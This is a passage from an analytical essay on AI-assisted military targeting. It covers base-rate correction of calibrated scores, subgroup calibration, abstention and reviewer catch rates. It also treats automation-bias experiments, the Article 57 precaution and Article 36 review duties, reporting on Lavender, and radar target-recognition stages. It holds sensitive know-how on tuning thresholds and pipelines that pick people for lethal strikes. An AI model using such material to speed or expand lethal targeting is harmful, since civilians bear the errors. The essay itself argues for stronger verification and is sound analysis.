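The correction follows from Bayes' theorem in its odds form, where a score multiplies the starting odds by how many times as common it is among targets as among non-targets. If fighters and civilians in the new place get the same spread of scores as those in the test, this multiplier stays the same and only the starting odds change:

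odds in the new place = odds expressed by the score × (starting odds in the new place ÷ starting odds in the test)

A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. The starting odds are 1 to 1 on a test set that is half targets, but 3 to 97 in the town. The corrected odds are 9 × 3/97, or 27 to 97, which is a probability of about 22%.

| Score, calibrated on a set that is half targets | Where 30% are fighters | In the town (3%) | Where 0.3% are fighters |
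|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 79% | 22% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 98% | 75% | 23% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 97% | 75% |

To be 90% sure in the town, an officer would need a test-set score of about 99.7%. Small errors at the top of the scale become large ones in the town, where a test-set score of 99% corresponds to 75% and a score of 99.9% corresponds to 97%. Testers need a great many trials to tell an error rate of one in a hundred from one in a thousand.

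The same formula works when fighters leave the town during a campaign, but its accuracy depends on the estimate of how many remain. Statisticians can try to estimate the base rate from the scores themselves. One method, EMQ, averages the scores to get a first estimate, corrects every score with that estimate, averages again, and repeats until the estimate settles. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) found EMQ among the best methods overall, but no method was best under every kind of change. EMQ assumes that only the proportions of fighters and civilians have changed. If displacement raises the scores of civilians, EMQ will treat part of that rise as an influx of fighters and further raise everyone's estimated probability of being a fighter.

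### Neighbourhoods and individuals

A score can be well calibrated for a whole town but not for one part of it, just as the list's average precision was wrong for taxi drivers. Suppose 1,000 people score 90% and 900 of them are fighters. Of these people, 200 live in the harbour district, where the armed group controls the port and every docker has to phone its members. Only 120 of the 200 are fighters, compared with 780 of the 800 people elsewhere. Among people who score 90%, then, 60% are fighters in the harbour district and 97.5% are fighters in the rest of the town. If the army's next operation is in the harbour district, the score's overall calibration record is misleading.

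Testers can check for this by repeating the count for each district, age group and occupation. The same check applies to image models. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) measures the calibration of satellite image models separately for clear and cloudy areas, and finds that some are consistently overconfident under cloud.

Multicalibration is calibration across many overlapping groups at once. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) describes a result that strong multicalibration is equivalent to the ability to predict one's own errors accurately. This suggests a practical test, in which an army could train a second model on flags it has already checked to predict which flags are wrong. If the second model predicts errors better than the aid's own scores do, those scores are off for some group of people, even if nobody had thought of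 checking that group.

The groups eventually become too small to check. Ten districts, five age bands and twenty occupations make 1,000 combinations, so the 1,000 people who scored 90% average about one per combination. A single person either is a fighter or is not, and either result is compatible with a score of 60% or 97%, so no finite record can prove that a score is calibrated for one individual. A 50-year-old docker belongs to the harbour district, his age group and his occupation, and each may have a different share of fighters. The most defensible choice is usually the narrowest group with enough checked cases, as long as the army chooses the groups before it sees the names. An officer who chooses afterwards can often find a group that gives him the probability he wants.

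### Whether Lavender's rating is a probability

+972 Magazine described the rating that Lavender gave each person, from 1 to 100, as "expressing how likely it is that they are a militant". Wolf relies on this report and treats the rating as the probability that the person is an operative. A few pages later he suggests that 100 may have meant that a person showed all the features the software looked for, and 1 that the person showed none. A count of features is not a probability, because in Wolf's own example with ten signs, the probability when one sign is missing depends on which one it is.

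The rating could also be a rank. If a rating above 90 meant the top tenth of residents, it would cover 230,000 people. With the 35,000 fighters assumed earlier for Gaza's two main armed groups, at most about 15% of those people could be fighters.

The ratings conflict with the other reported figures if they are read as percentages. If 90% of the 37,000 names on the list were correct, only about 1,700 of the 35,000 fighters were among the other 2.26 million residents, or fewer than one in a thousand of them. But the lowest possible rating, 1, would give each of those residents a 1% chance of being a fighter, which implies more than 22,000 fighters. So at least the lowest ratings were probably not calibrated probabilities, though a rating of 1 might have meant "1% or less".

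The reported check of several hundred names produced only one average for the whole list, so it can't show whether the ratings were calibrated. That average could be 90% whether or not someone rated 95 was more likely to be a fighter than someone rated 85. To turn the ratings into probabilities, the staff would have had to check random samples at each level, including levels below the threshold.

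RUSI imagines a model that identifies a militant "with a certainty of X%", and argues that analysts and commanders must understand how the model produced that certainty. This seems right, but they also need to know how often people given the same percentage turned out to be militants, which an explanation of the model's reasoning would not show.

### Scores under changed conditions

Engineers can often repair calibration after training. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides the software's raw outputs by a constant fitted on cases with known answers. For an aid that decides between two classes, the raw output is the logarithm of the odds, so a constant of 2 replaces the odds by their square root. A score of 99% (odds of 99 to 1) becomes 91% (about 10 to 1). Isotonic regression instead fits a rising step function from scores to observed frequencies. Both methods must be fitted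 on cases that resemble those in which the army will use the aid.

Lehmann and colleagues trained a simple classifier on top of each of 16 image networks, using four collections of satellite and aerial images sorted by scene type or land cover. They then degraded the test images with artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur, each at five levels.

On clear images, the classifiers averaged 84% accuracy with a calibration error of about 4 percentage points. At the third level of cloud, accuracy fell to 34%, and calibration error rose to 40 points for networks first trained on satellite or aerial images and 24 points for those first trained on ordinary photographs. Nearly all the classifiers were overconfident. It was almost impossible to predict which network would be best calibrated under cloud from which was best calibrated on clear images.

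Temperature scaling fitted on 400 clear images did not reduce the error, which went from 40.0 points to 40.3. Replacing the simple classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 3.6 points to 10.8. The clouds were artificial. The networks themselves were not retrained, and a fully retrained system might do better.

Tests on real changes in data gave more hopeful results. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on data from different scanners, hospitals, places or populations. The best repair for a single model was to add pictures of textures, unrelated to the task, to the cases used for recalibration. They added about one picture for every ten cases and labelled each picture as equally likely to belong to any class. This makes the recalibrated model less sure about unfamiliar images. Calibration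 improved on the changed data in all eight tasks but became worse on the original data in several. Averaging the outputs of three models also helped, but combining this with the texture pictures often did harm. Recent methods designed for changed conditions were not reliably better than simple ones.

Newer networks may be less prone to overconfidence. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current-generation vision models stayed much better calibrated than older ones on corrupted and unfamiliar images, and that some were underconfident. This may be partly because an underconfident model becomes better calibrated when harder images lower its accuracy to match its confidence. If so, its confidence scores are closer to its actual accuracy in bad conditions, even though it makes more mistakes there.

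When software has to find objects in a scene, better calibration also may not bring better detection. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews an experiment on foggy street scenes in which isotonic regression improved calibration, but the fog still made the software worse at locating objects. It notes that developers choose their thresholds once, on familiar data, so they cannot guarantee what share of objects the software will miss in fog.

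Recalibrating for each new place would solve much of this, but it requires data from that place labelled with the correct answers. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in unfamiliar settings, calls recalibration without such labels difficult. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) finds that current methods for adapting to new, unlabelled data overestimate the model's accuracy on that data, and proposes estimating the accuracy from the data instead. An army that enters a new district has plenty of unlabelled data, but it usually cannot find out who was really a fighter until much later, if ever.

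### Letting an aid abstain

An aid can return "unknown" for doubtful cases and leave them to analysts, an option that Kerns included in his 2007 tool for comparing target recognition software. Suppose the invented aid with d′ = 3 has calibrated scores and returns "unknown" whenever the probability that someone is a fighter is between 10% and 90%. It refers about 4,130 of the town's adults to analysts, 1,540 of them fighters and 2,590 civilians. It scores about 1,040 fighters and 34 civilians above 90%. In law, the people it refers to analysts count as civilians as long as the doubt lasts.

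The accuracy an aid can gain by abstaining depends on how accurate it is to begin with. Rabanser and Papernot show that if an aid answers a share c of cases and would be right on a share a of all cases, its accuracy on the cases it answers is at most a ÷ c (or 100%, if c is smaller than a). The average classifier under the third level of cloud was right 34% of the time. Withholding the 10% of answers most likely to be wrong could raise that to 38% at best. To be right 90% of the time, the classifier would have to abstain on 62% of the images, even if every answer it withheld was wrong.

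Real software does worse than this limit, and recalibration barely helps. If a method preserves the order of the scores, the software accepts the same cases at any given share of answers. On photographs in 100 categories, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling improved the calibration of three networks but hardly reduced their distance from the limit. Averaging five networks did reduce it, because it changed the order of the scores. The distance grew on corrupted photographs and on tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied none of the training data, where the software became "over-confidently wrong".

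Lehmann and colleagues found the same in satellite images. Dropping the least confident tenth of answers raised accuracy on clear images, but the gain shrank towards zero as cloud thickened. Missing evidence may not lower confidence much either. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that the confidence of Google's Gemini model changed only modestly when it received a third as many video frames.

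Abstention may work better if it also depends on how unfamiliar the input is. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) treats the decision to abstain as a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the input is among cases the model gets right and among cases it gets wrong. The resulting rules, some of which combine the model's outputs with the input's distance from the training data, did better than earlier rules on inputs that differed from that data. A targeting aid with such a rule could withhold flags in a district whose phone records differ from those in its training data, even when the scores are high.

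### A calibrated score and the certainty threshold

The main benefit of calibration for a commander is that a weak aid gives him a short list of targets instead of an unreliable one. Suppose a weaker aid has d′ = 2, so that its bell curves for fighters and civilians overlap more. Its developers calibrate it on a set that is half targets, and the commander attacks only people it rates at least 90% likely to be fighters. Without the correction for the base rate, he strikes about 1,380 fighters and 1,740 civilians in the town. With the correction, he strikes about 100 fighters and 6 civilians, although the software ranks people in the same order. He strikes about 1,730 fewer civilians, but he also misses about 1,280 fighters he would otherwise have struck.

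Commanders can also use calibrated scores to notice when the aid has gone wrong. A list of 200 people with an average score of 96% should contain about eight civilians. If later checks find thirty, the scores are no longer calibrated.

Calibration cannot make the aid better at telling fighters from civilians. The commander with the weaker aid would need better evidence to get a longer list at the same threshold. Calibration also cannot correct the proxy label, since testers calibrate the scores against whatever category they treat as correct. If the aid predicts who is on the armed group's payroll, which includes cooks and clerks, a perfectly calibrated score of 100% still means only an 88% chance that the person is a fighter. Meeting a 90% threshold would require further evidence of what the person does for the group.

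## Precaution in setting, testing and checking the aid

A calibrated score gives an attacker a probability, but Article 57 of Additional Protocol I also governs what the attacker must do to learn more before striking. Many of those steps come long before anyone looks at a name.

### The meaning of "everything feasible"

Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and does not have special legal protection, as a hospital does. The usual definition of "feasible", which Human Rights Watch takes from a 1996 treaty on mines and booby-traps, is "practicable or practically possible", taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Less verification is therefore feasible for a patrol under fire than for a headquarters with a week to check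 the target.

Most rules of the law of war make no exception for military burden. Wolf points out that a state cannot lawfully bomb a civilian building on purpose because sparing it would be too burdensome. But it can lawfully skip a possible check if the military burden is too great, which might mean delay, extra staff, danger to its own troops, or fighters escaping.

This exception applies only to the duty to check. If the enemy has jammed every sensor and no further check is possible, an army may have done everything feasible and still not be allowed to strike, because a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Wolf similarly argues that an attack made without the omitted check must still meet the minimum standards of distinction and proportionality. An officer in the invented town whose list has a precision of 39% cannot defend striking from it by showing that he had no time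 to improve it.

### From the final click back to the threshold

Most discussion of targeting aids and precaution concerns the person who approves the target, especially how much time and training that person has. Israel and some commentators add that Israeli staff verify targets as they would without an aid. Wolf agrees that the usual checks must continue, but he extends the duty to verify to every stage. He therefore also looks for precautions in the army's earlier decisions, because each of them changes how many civilians end up on the list.

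The army first chooses a method. If having analysts sort people by hand is slower than using an aid but produces fewer mistakes, choosing the slower method is a possible precaution. Wolf says there is no intrinsic reason why the aid must be the worse of the two. If it is better, using it might be the precaution. The army then chooses the features the aid will use. A more complex combination of features might halve the number of mistakes but take longer to develop and compute.

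The last of these choices is the threshold, the share of signs a person must show before the aid lists them as a target. In Wolf's example, a person who shows every sign has a 99% probability of being a target, but only half of the real targets show every sign. Lowering the threshold to 90% of the signs finds more of the targets but also lists more civilians as targets. A commander has to quantify both effects before judging which setting is a feasible precaution.

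In the town, raising the threshold from 1.72 to 2.9 removes about 3,980 civilians and 1,080 fighters from the list. An engineer can make this change in a few seconds without a reviewer. If the duty to verify applied only to the final approval, the law of precaution would not cover the choice of threshold, the decision that matters most to the town's civilians.

Wolf's first precaution in choosing the features is to measure the error rate. An army that does not know how often its aid is wrong cannot tell how many civilians a further check would spare, so it cannot judge whether the check is feasible. Measuring the error rate on a sample also takes far less work than investigating everyone the aid lists. If a thorough investigation of one person takes four hours, a random sample of 300 names takes 1,200 hours, or 30 analysts for a week. Investigating all 37,000 names that Lavender reportedly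 listed at its peak would take 148,000 hours. The sample seems feasible for any army that can run such an aid.

But a measurement of accuracy can also be misused. According to the officers' account of Lavender, the Israeli army checked a sample of names and took the result as permission to stop examining the evidence behind each one. An average accuracy of 90% does not make it infeasible to look for the 10% of names that are wrong.

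### Two meanings of "rate of false positives"

Wolf defines the rate of false positives as the rate at which a system wrongly classifies non-targets as targets, which is the usual meaning in this field. In his examples, however, he uses the term for the share of flags that are wrong. He describes a high rate as one where "two out of ten potential targets classified are false positives", and he converts a 99% probability that a listed person is a target into a rate of 1 in 100.

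This matters for his argument about feasibility. He writes that halving a rate of two in ten would bring a large humanitarian benefit, but halving a rate of one in 100 would bring a considerably smaller one, so the second improvement may not be worth its cost. Suppose an officer reads "one in 100" in a test report on the town's aid, which was set to find 75% of the fighters.

| What "one in 100" means | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Wrong flags | Civilians spared by halving the rate |
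|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of all civilians are flagged | 2,250 | 970 | 30% | 485 |
| 1% of all flags are wrong | 2,250 | 23 | 1% | 11 |

If the error rate has the first meaning, the better software spares 485 people, and the army would need a very good reason to refuse it. An officer who took the test report's figure in the second meaning would expect the software to spare eleven people and might refuse it. Manufacturers' test reports usually give the first kind of rate, but Wolf's legal reasoning depends on the second.

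### Weighing civilians spared against military cost

Wolf considers a precaution feasible when the civilians it spares outweigh the military disadvantage it causes. He adds that this test differs from proportionality and need not balance the two considerations in the same way, but someone still has to decide which outweighs the other.

The formula works well for easy cases. It explains why nobody has to spend a month confirming the identity of an obvious tank. It also ranks precautions sensibly. For each fighter dropped from the list, raising the town's threshold to 2.9 spares fewer than four civilians, while the reviewer described in the next part spares about 25. An army with enough reviewer time therefore has a much better precaution available than the threshold alone.

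Wolf compares error rates, but the benefit of a precaution also depends on the number of people listed. Halving a 20% error rate on a list of 100 names spares ten people, while halving a 1% rate on a list of 37,000 spares 185. So an aid that produces very long lists can require more precaution than a less accurate one that produces short lists.

A commander who counts every rejected name as a lost target also overstates the military loss from checking, because thousands of those names belong to civilians. A strike on a civilian uses a bomb, a crew and an intelligence lead that could have gone to a real target, so removing wrong names saves the army resources. Fighters removed by mistake may be identified again later from better evidence.

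The most serious doubt about Wolf's formula is whether it fits the treaty's text. The treaty requires "everything feasible", and the definition of feasible as "practicable or practically possible" sounds more like a limit set by what an army can do than an instruction to weigh values. Suppose a check would delay each strike by six hours and spare one civilian in every 200 strikes. If nothing urgent depends on those six hours, the check is plainly practicable, and the ordinary meaning of the words requires it. Under Wolf's formula, a commander who valued tempo highly could refuse it. Wolf's reading is defensible because the definition mentions military considerations, but it seems best to apply it only to checks that are burdensome or dangerous, and to require easy checks without any weighing.

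### The reviewer as a second test

A person who checks an aid's flags is a second test applied to the output of the first. Two rates describe him: the share of wrong flags that he rejects and the share of correct flags that he rejects by mistake. (Wolf calls the first his "detection rate". "Catch rate" avoids confusion with the aid's detection rate.) The odds form of Bayes' theorem applies again:

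odds after review = odds before review × (share of correct flags he passes ÷ share of wrong flags he passes)

At a threshold of 1.72, the town's list holds 2,700 fighters and 4,160 civilians. If the reviewer uses independent evidence, such as drone footage or an informant's report, and rejects 80% of the wrong flags and 5% of the correct ones, the odds that a person still on the list is a fighter are multiplied by 0.95 ÷ 0.20, or 4.75.

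| Review | Wrong flags rejected | Correct flags rejected | Fighters left | Civilians left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 2,700 | 4,160 | 39% |
| A weak check | 10% | 0% | 2,700 | 3,740 | 42% |
| Independent evidence | 80% | 5% | 2,565 | 830 | about 75% |
| Two reviewers, each with separate evidence | 96% | 10% | 2,440 | 170 | 94% |

Even the good reviewer leaves a quarter of the list wrong, and the weak reviewer hardly changes anything. In both cases, an army could truthfully say that a human had approved every target.

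The bottom row holds only if the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. If both read the same informant's report, a lie in it will mislead them both, and the second signature adds little.

### Why the aid's own evidence adds little

Wolf distinguishes two ways to catch a wrong flag. The reviewer can apply a feature the aid has not used, or look at some of the aid's own data and ask whether the result seems right, which Wolf calls a human plausibility test. He doubts that anyone could retrace how an aid combined its many signs in the time a military operation allows.

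More time for review would help only up to a point. The aid flagged the taxi driver because his phone records resemble a fighter's, and a reviewer who reads the same records will see the same resemblance and may find it convincing. If the aid's score already summarised everything in the records, even a perfect reader of them could do no better than a higher threshold. In practice a reviewer can do somewhat better, because he may notice errors in the data the aid received, such as a corrupted file, two men with the same name, or a phone that changed hands. But if the data are accurate and an innocent man's behaviour happens to look suspicious, the reviewer cannot tell from the records that he is innocent.

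In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026), volunteers looked at pairs of faces that commercial facial recognition software had wrongly matched. They had not seen the software's decisions, so they could not defer to them. They caught some of the false matches, but fewer when the software used a stricter threshold. The false matches that pass a strict threshold are presumably the pairs that look most alike to people as well as to software.

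Something similar would probably happen in the town. At a threshold of 2.9, the list has 1,620 fighters and 180 civilians. A reviewer who caught 80% of the wrong flags would raise precision from 90% to 98%. But those 180 are the civilians whose records look most like a fighter's, and if he catches only 30% of them, precision rises only to 92%. An army should therefore measure its reviewers' catch rate at the threshold it uses.

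### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output too readily, even when other evidence contradicts it. Its opposite is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from software. Experiments have found both, and the sizes of the effects vary widely.

| Experiment | Participants | Result when the advice was wrong, or random |
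|---|---|---|
| Identifying aircraft | 236 West Point cadets and 702 young members of the public | Cadets followed it in 8% of cases, the public in 18% |
| Deciding whether to fire on a stranger, who might be armed | 81 Australian officer cadets | No significant effect on their choices |
| Telling enemies from civilians from memory | 135 people | They reversed their first answer in 58% of cases |
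| Reading mammograms | 27 radiologists | Correct readings fell from about 80% to between 20% and 46% |
| Assessing tissue slides | Medical experts, 560 assessments | They gave up a correct judgment in 7% of assessments |

The aircraft experiment comes from Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aeroplane was friendly, using three visible features. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The percentages are adjusted for differences between the groups and cover the easier rounds, in which people could check the features for themselves. Participants also failed to adopt correct advice in about 45% of trials in both groups, though some may simply have been confident in their first answer. (The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so the groups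 may differ in more than their training.)

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed cadets short films in which a stranger holding a rifle, a camera or a phone approached friendly troops. Some films carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The cadets knew that the labels could be wrong and could see what the stranger was holding.

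*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants could not check a robot's advice. They saw a rapid series of aerial images marked as enemy or ally, then had to recall how one of them had been marked. The robot agreed or disagreed with their answers at random. Participants were right 72% of the time before its advice, but only 54% of the time after it disagreed, which is barely better than guessing. Those who were less sure of themselves deferred to it more often.

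The contrast suggests that independent evidence matters more than character or rank. People mostly trust their eyes when they can see the rifle, and tend to defer to the aid when they have only a vague impression. An officer who approves names from a population-scoring aid is much closer to the second situation, because he cannot see whether a man is a fighter and seldom learns later whether he was right.

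Expertise gives only limited protection against automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. The evidence for it was much weaker where experts did tasks from their own work, and five of the nine studies used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. But the radiologists in the table were experts doing a familiar task. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility.

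An army may have the same effect on its reviewers by telling them that an aid is 90% accurate. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). This is reasonable if the tests were good and resembled the present conditions. Otherwise, the advertised figure lowers the catch rate when the aid is worse than advertised. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people make more of these errors with automation that is consistently very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies.

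In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), the study of tissue slides, experts under time pressure abandoned correct judgments no more often than others did, but their mistakes were larger. Across all 560 assessments, wrong advice led experts to change 38 correct judgments to wrong ones, and correct advice led them to correct 29 wrong ones.

The largest military experiment found aversion to the AI system. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) presented a replica of a real targeting system to Israeli military personnel (2,015 of them, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026)). Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer and one of the investigators, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system,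 especially if many bystanders might die. More detailed information removed the difference.

That result is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers always defer to software. It does not show what share of the software's mistakes reviewers catch, because a reviewer can be warier of software than of colleagues and still approve most of its mistakes. The study also tested individuals, and Kahn and colleagues note that an army's standing procedures can instruct staff to trust an aid more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the reviewers' own psychology makes little difference.

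An army could measure its reviewers' catch rate by slipping the files of 200 known civilians into their queue, with a safeguard that prevents any approval from reaching a pilot. If the reviewers approve 180 of them as targets, their catch rate is 10%, and the review belongs in the second row of the earlier table. This test would cost almost nothing, so it is difficult to call infeasible.

### Twenty seconds and one question

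The reported 20-second check that a Lavender name was male works as a second test that keeps every correct flag and removes only the wrong flags on women. If a tenth of the wrong flags in the town are on women, the check raises precision from 39% to 42% and leaves 3,740 civilians on the list. If 90% of the 37,000 names on the reported list were correct and a tenth of the other 3,700 were women, it would remove 370 names and leave 3,330 wrong ones.

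This check does not need a person either. Wolf treats sex as a feature that a human adds to those the aid uses, but he also describes an aid in which being female lowers the probability from 90% to 0.1%. Software that had each resident's sex on file could have applied the rule itself, and the officers could have spent their time on information it did not have.

The time available to check each name depended partly on the number of names and analysts. *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) cites the report that Lavender produced at least 37,000 recommendations in the first six weeks of the war. Checking each name once for 20 seconds would take about 206 hours. A hundred analysts working twelve-hour shifts every day could have spent about 80 minutes on each name over the same six weeks. Whether Israel had a hundred analysts free for this is unknown, but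 the comparison shows that 20 seconds was far from any natural limit on checking time.

The account remains disputed. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They also think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If so, the relevant precaution was the choice of threshold, and Wolf's argument applies equally to that choice.

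### More targets a day

Suppose, following an illustration by Shereshevsky, that analysts working by hand find 100 targets a year and an aid finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If a tenth of the targets are wrong with either method and the army strikes them all, wrong strikes rise from 10 a year to 1,825. If the aid has half the analysts' error rate, there are still more than 900 wrong strikes a year. To keep the number at 10, the aid's error rate would have to fall to about one in 1,800.

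Shereshevsky is concerned with lawful strikes. He and the law professor Yuval Shany argue that the law permits attacks on fighters without requiring them, and that armies used to hold back partly because they could not find every target, a limit that targeting aids remove. As remedies, they discuss allowing strikes based on such aids only against high-value targets, or presuming a strike unlawful if the expected harm to civilians exceeds a fixed number. Shereshevsky concedes that defining a high-value target would be difficult. He also leaves open whether armies determined to strike widely would have done much less damage without the software.

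A high volume of names also leaves reviewers less time to check each one. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System needed 20 people for targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003. If the two groups handled the same number of targets, each target now gets a hundredth of the staff time. Suppose a proper independent check takes four hours, so ten analysts working eight hours a day can check 20 names a day. If the aid supplies 50, the army can let 30 wait, hire more analysts, or cut each check to 96 minutes. The law does not oblige it to strike anyone, so it may always lawfully let names wait.

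An article in War on the Rocks (2026) calls this problem institutional. When an army prioritises throughput, the software narrows the options long before a commander realises that anyone has made a choice. A reviewer who sees only flagged names and the evidence supporting each flag is not prompted to consider the explanations that the aid left out.

### Whether haste can be an excuse

Human Rights Watch argues that a party to a conflict may not excuse missing precautions by citing time pressure that it created itself. If it chooses an AI-enabled method that leaves less time for verification, it cannot then claim that the lack of time made verification infeasible, because an army could otherwise reduce its legal duties by buying faster software.

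The military reply has two parts, and the first is that people still decide. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, while AI cut processes that took hours or days to seconds. An article in *JUSTICE* argues that AI tools leave intact the Israeli army's principle that only a commander can decide to use force. On this view, the software saves time in finding targets, which staff can spend checking them.

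That would be a good answer if armies spent the saved time on checking. Adding 180 verifiers to the 20 people in the Maven example would still leave a staff a tenth the size of the one in 2003. But when armies present the gain as a shorter interval between detection and attack, they have used the saved time to attack sooner. Witnesses raised a related concern in September 2026, telling Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

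The other part of the reply is stronger. Speed has military value, the definition of "feasible" includes military considerations, and the enemy often determines how much time is available. A rocket launcher may fire and move while an officer spends an hour verifying it. Wolf's formula supports this, since it counts delay as a disadvantage.

The two positions can be reconciled by looking at the source of the time pressure. A launcher that is about to fire leaves an officer little time to check the target, whatever software the army owns. When the target is a junior fighter who sleeps at the same address every night, only the length of the target list hurries the officer. According to the reports on Gaza, a second program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted operators when a listed man came home. An army that can wait for that alert has time to check the man's identity.

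### Calling off an attack

Verification continues after an attack is approved. The duty to verify applies to those who plan or decide upon an attack. Article 57(2)(b) does not specify who must call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful, so that duty also covers a pilot or drone operator who sees children in the yard.

With an aid, the evidence that should stop an attack may arrive in an office far from the pilot. Suppose the town's commander has correctly approved 1,000 fighters as targets, the strikes come three weeks later on average, and each week 2% of the listed men surrender, are captured or leave the group. By then about 59 of them are no longer lawful targets. The aid could help by rescoring the list every day instead of only adding names, provided that lower scores reach the people holding the weapons.

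The duty to cancel is harder to apply to mistakes in the aid itself. If staff discover that the training data included civil defence workers, that does not make it apparent that any particular man on the list is a civilian, so the duty to cancel may not yet apply to him. But the duty to verify still applies to every strike that has not happened, and staff now have a specific reason to doubt the list. The natural response is to suspend strikes that rely on the aid until someone has rechecked the names.

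### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. States that are not party to the Protocol, such as the United States, are not bound by the article but may review weapons under their own policies.

A targeting aid destroys nothing itself, so it is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, and armies have never submitted every map or card index to a legal review. Israel describes its system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, which would put it in the same category as those tools. But "method of warfare" is broad enough to include how an army selects whom to attack, and Wolf himself writes of a method of warfare that classifies targets by combined proxy features. Human Rights Watch treats the review as one way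 to learn how such systems behave.

The better test is probably what the aid does in practice. If reviewers investigate each name with independent evidence and reject most of the wrong ones, the aid resembles an index. If they catch only a tenth of the mistakes, its output largely determines who is attacked, even if it is called a database. A state cannot know which kind of aid it has without measuring how many errors its reviewers catch. So there is a good case for reviewing any aid that will propose people or buildings for attack, together with its threshold and the staff who will use it.

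Such a review would need at least the following, for each kind of place in which the army means to use the aid:

- the detection rate and false-positive rate at the intended threshold, with a margin of error, and the precision they imply for a low and a high estimate of the share of fighters
- a comparison between the proxy label and legal status, so that cooks and police officers do not count as correct flags
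- the reviewers' catch rate, measured with the evidence and time they will really have
- the error rate in finding the listed person afterwards

The review should also state which changes would end the approval. Approval of the town's aid at a threshold of 2.9, which put 180 civilians on the list, does not cover a threshold of 1.72, which puts 4,160 on it. Retraining the software or moving it to another region also changes the error rates.

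Testing before fielding cannot settle all of this. Human Rights Watch warns that simulations and trials give only a partial picture, that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for another, and that armies should not finish their testing on real people. An army could meet much of that objection by first running a trial in which nobody may strike on the aid's output. On entering a new town, it would run the aid for two weeks, investigate a random sample of the flags, and only then decide on a threshold. The delay is a military disadvantage, and in a fast campaign commanders will say that it is infeasible. They could still fight during those two weeks with their earlier methods.

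## What decades of testing target recognition have shown

Since the early 1980s, engineers have tested software that recognises military vehicles. Of all targeting aids, this software has the longest record of how well accuracy in a test predicts performance elsewhere. *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs* (Ratches, Walters and colleagues, 1997) reviewed ten years of this work for the US Army, which had evaluated more than 75 automatic target recognition (ATR) systems. The Army tested many of them on the same 1:400 scale model landscape, with tanks, rocks and trees painted to look as they would through a thermal camera. Because the landscape stayed the same, testers could compare systems from different years.

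The early systems found at most 70% of the targets in low clutter (clutter is everything in a scene that does not interest the observer), and they identified the type of vehicle little better than chance. They also performed significantly worse on targets or surroundings outside their training data. By the early 1990s, newer systems found about 80% of targets in low to medium clutter but still raised many false alarms. Nobody had managed to measure clutter, so trained observers graded scenes as low, medium or high by eye, and a figure such as "80% in medium clutter" depends partly on who did the grading.

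### Three stages of radar software

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory worked with synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes gathered along an aircraft's flight path to produce detailed images, day or night and through cloud. The laboratory's 1993 system cut false alarms from 30 to 0.3 per square kilometre, and each of its three stages removed a different kind of object.

The first stage, the prescreener, looks for pixels that are much brighter than their surroundings. It flags a pixel when

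(X − μ) ÷ σ > K

where X is the pixel's brightness, μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of a ring of pixels around it, and K is the threshold. If background brightness followed a bell curve, a given K would produce the same rate of false alarms everywhere, so engineers call this a constant-false-alarm-rate detector. Novak and colleagues point out that detailed radar images do not follow a bell curve and that the rate is therefore not always constant. They set K low enough to catch every uncamouflaged vehicle, which is why the prescreener raised so many false alarms.

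The second stage measures texture. A vehicle reflects most energy from a few very bright points, whereas trees and rocks reflect more evenly. This stage rejects most natural objects but lets most buildings and bridges through. The third stage compares each remaining object with stored views of a tank, an armoured personnel carrier and a howitzer, 72 of each. If no view matches well enough, it labels the object clutter. Otherwise it gives the object the label of the best match.

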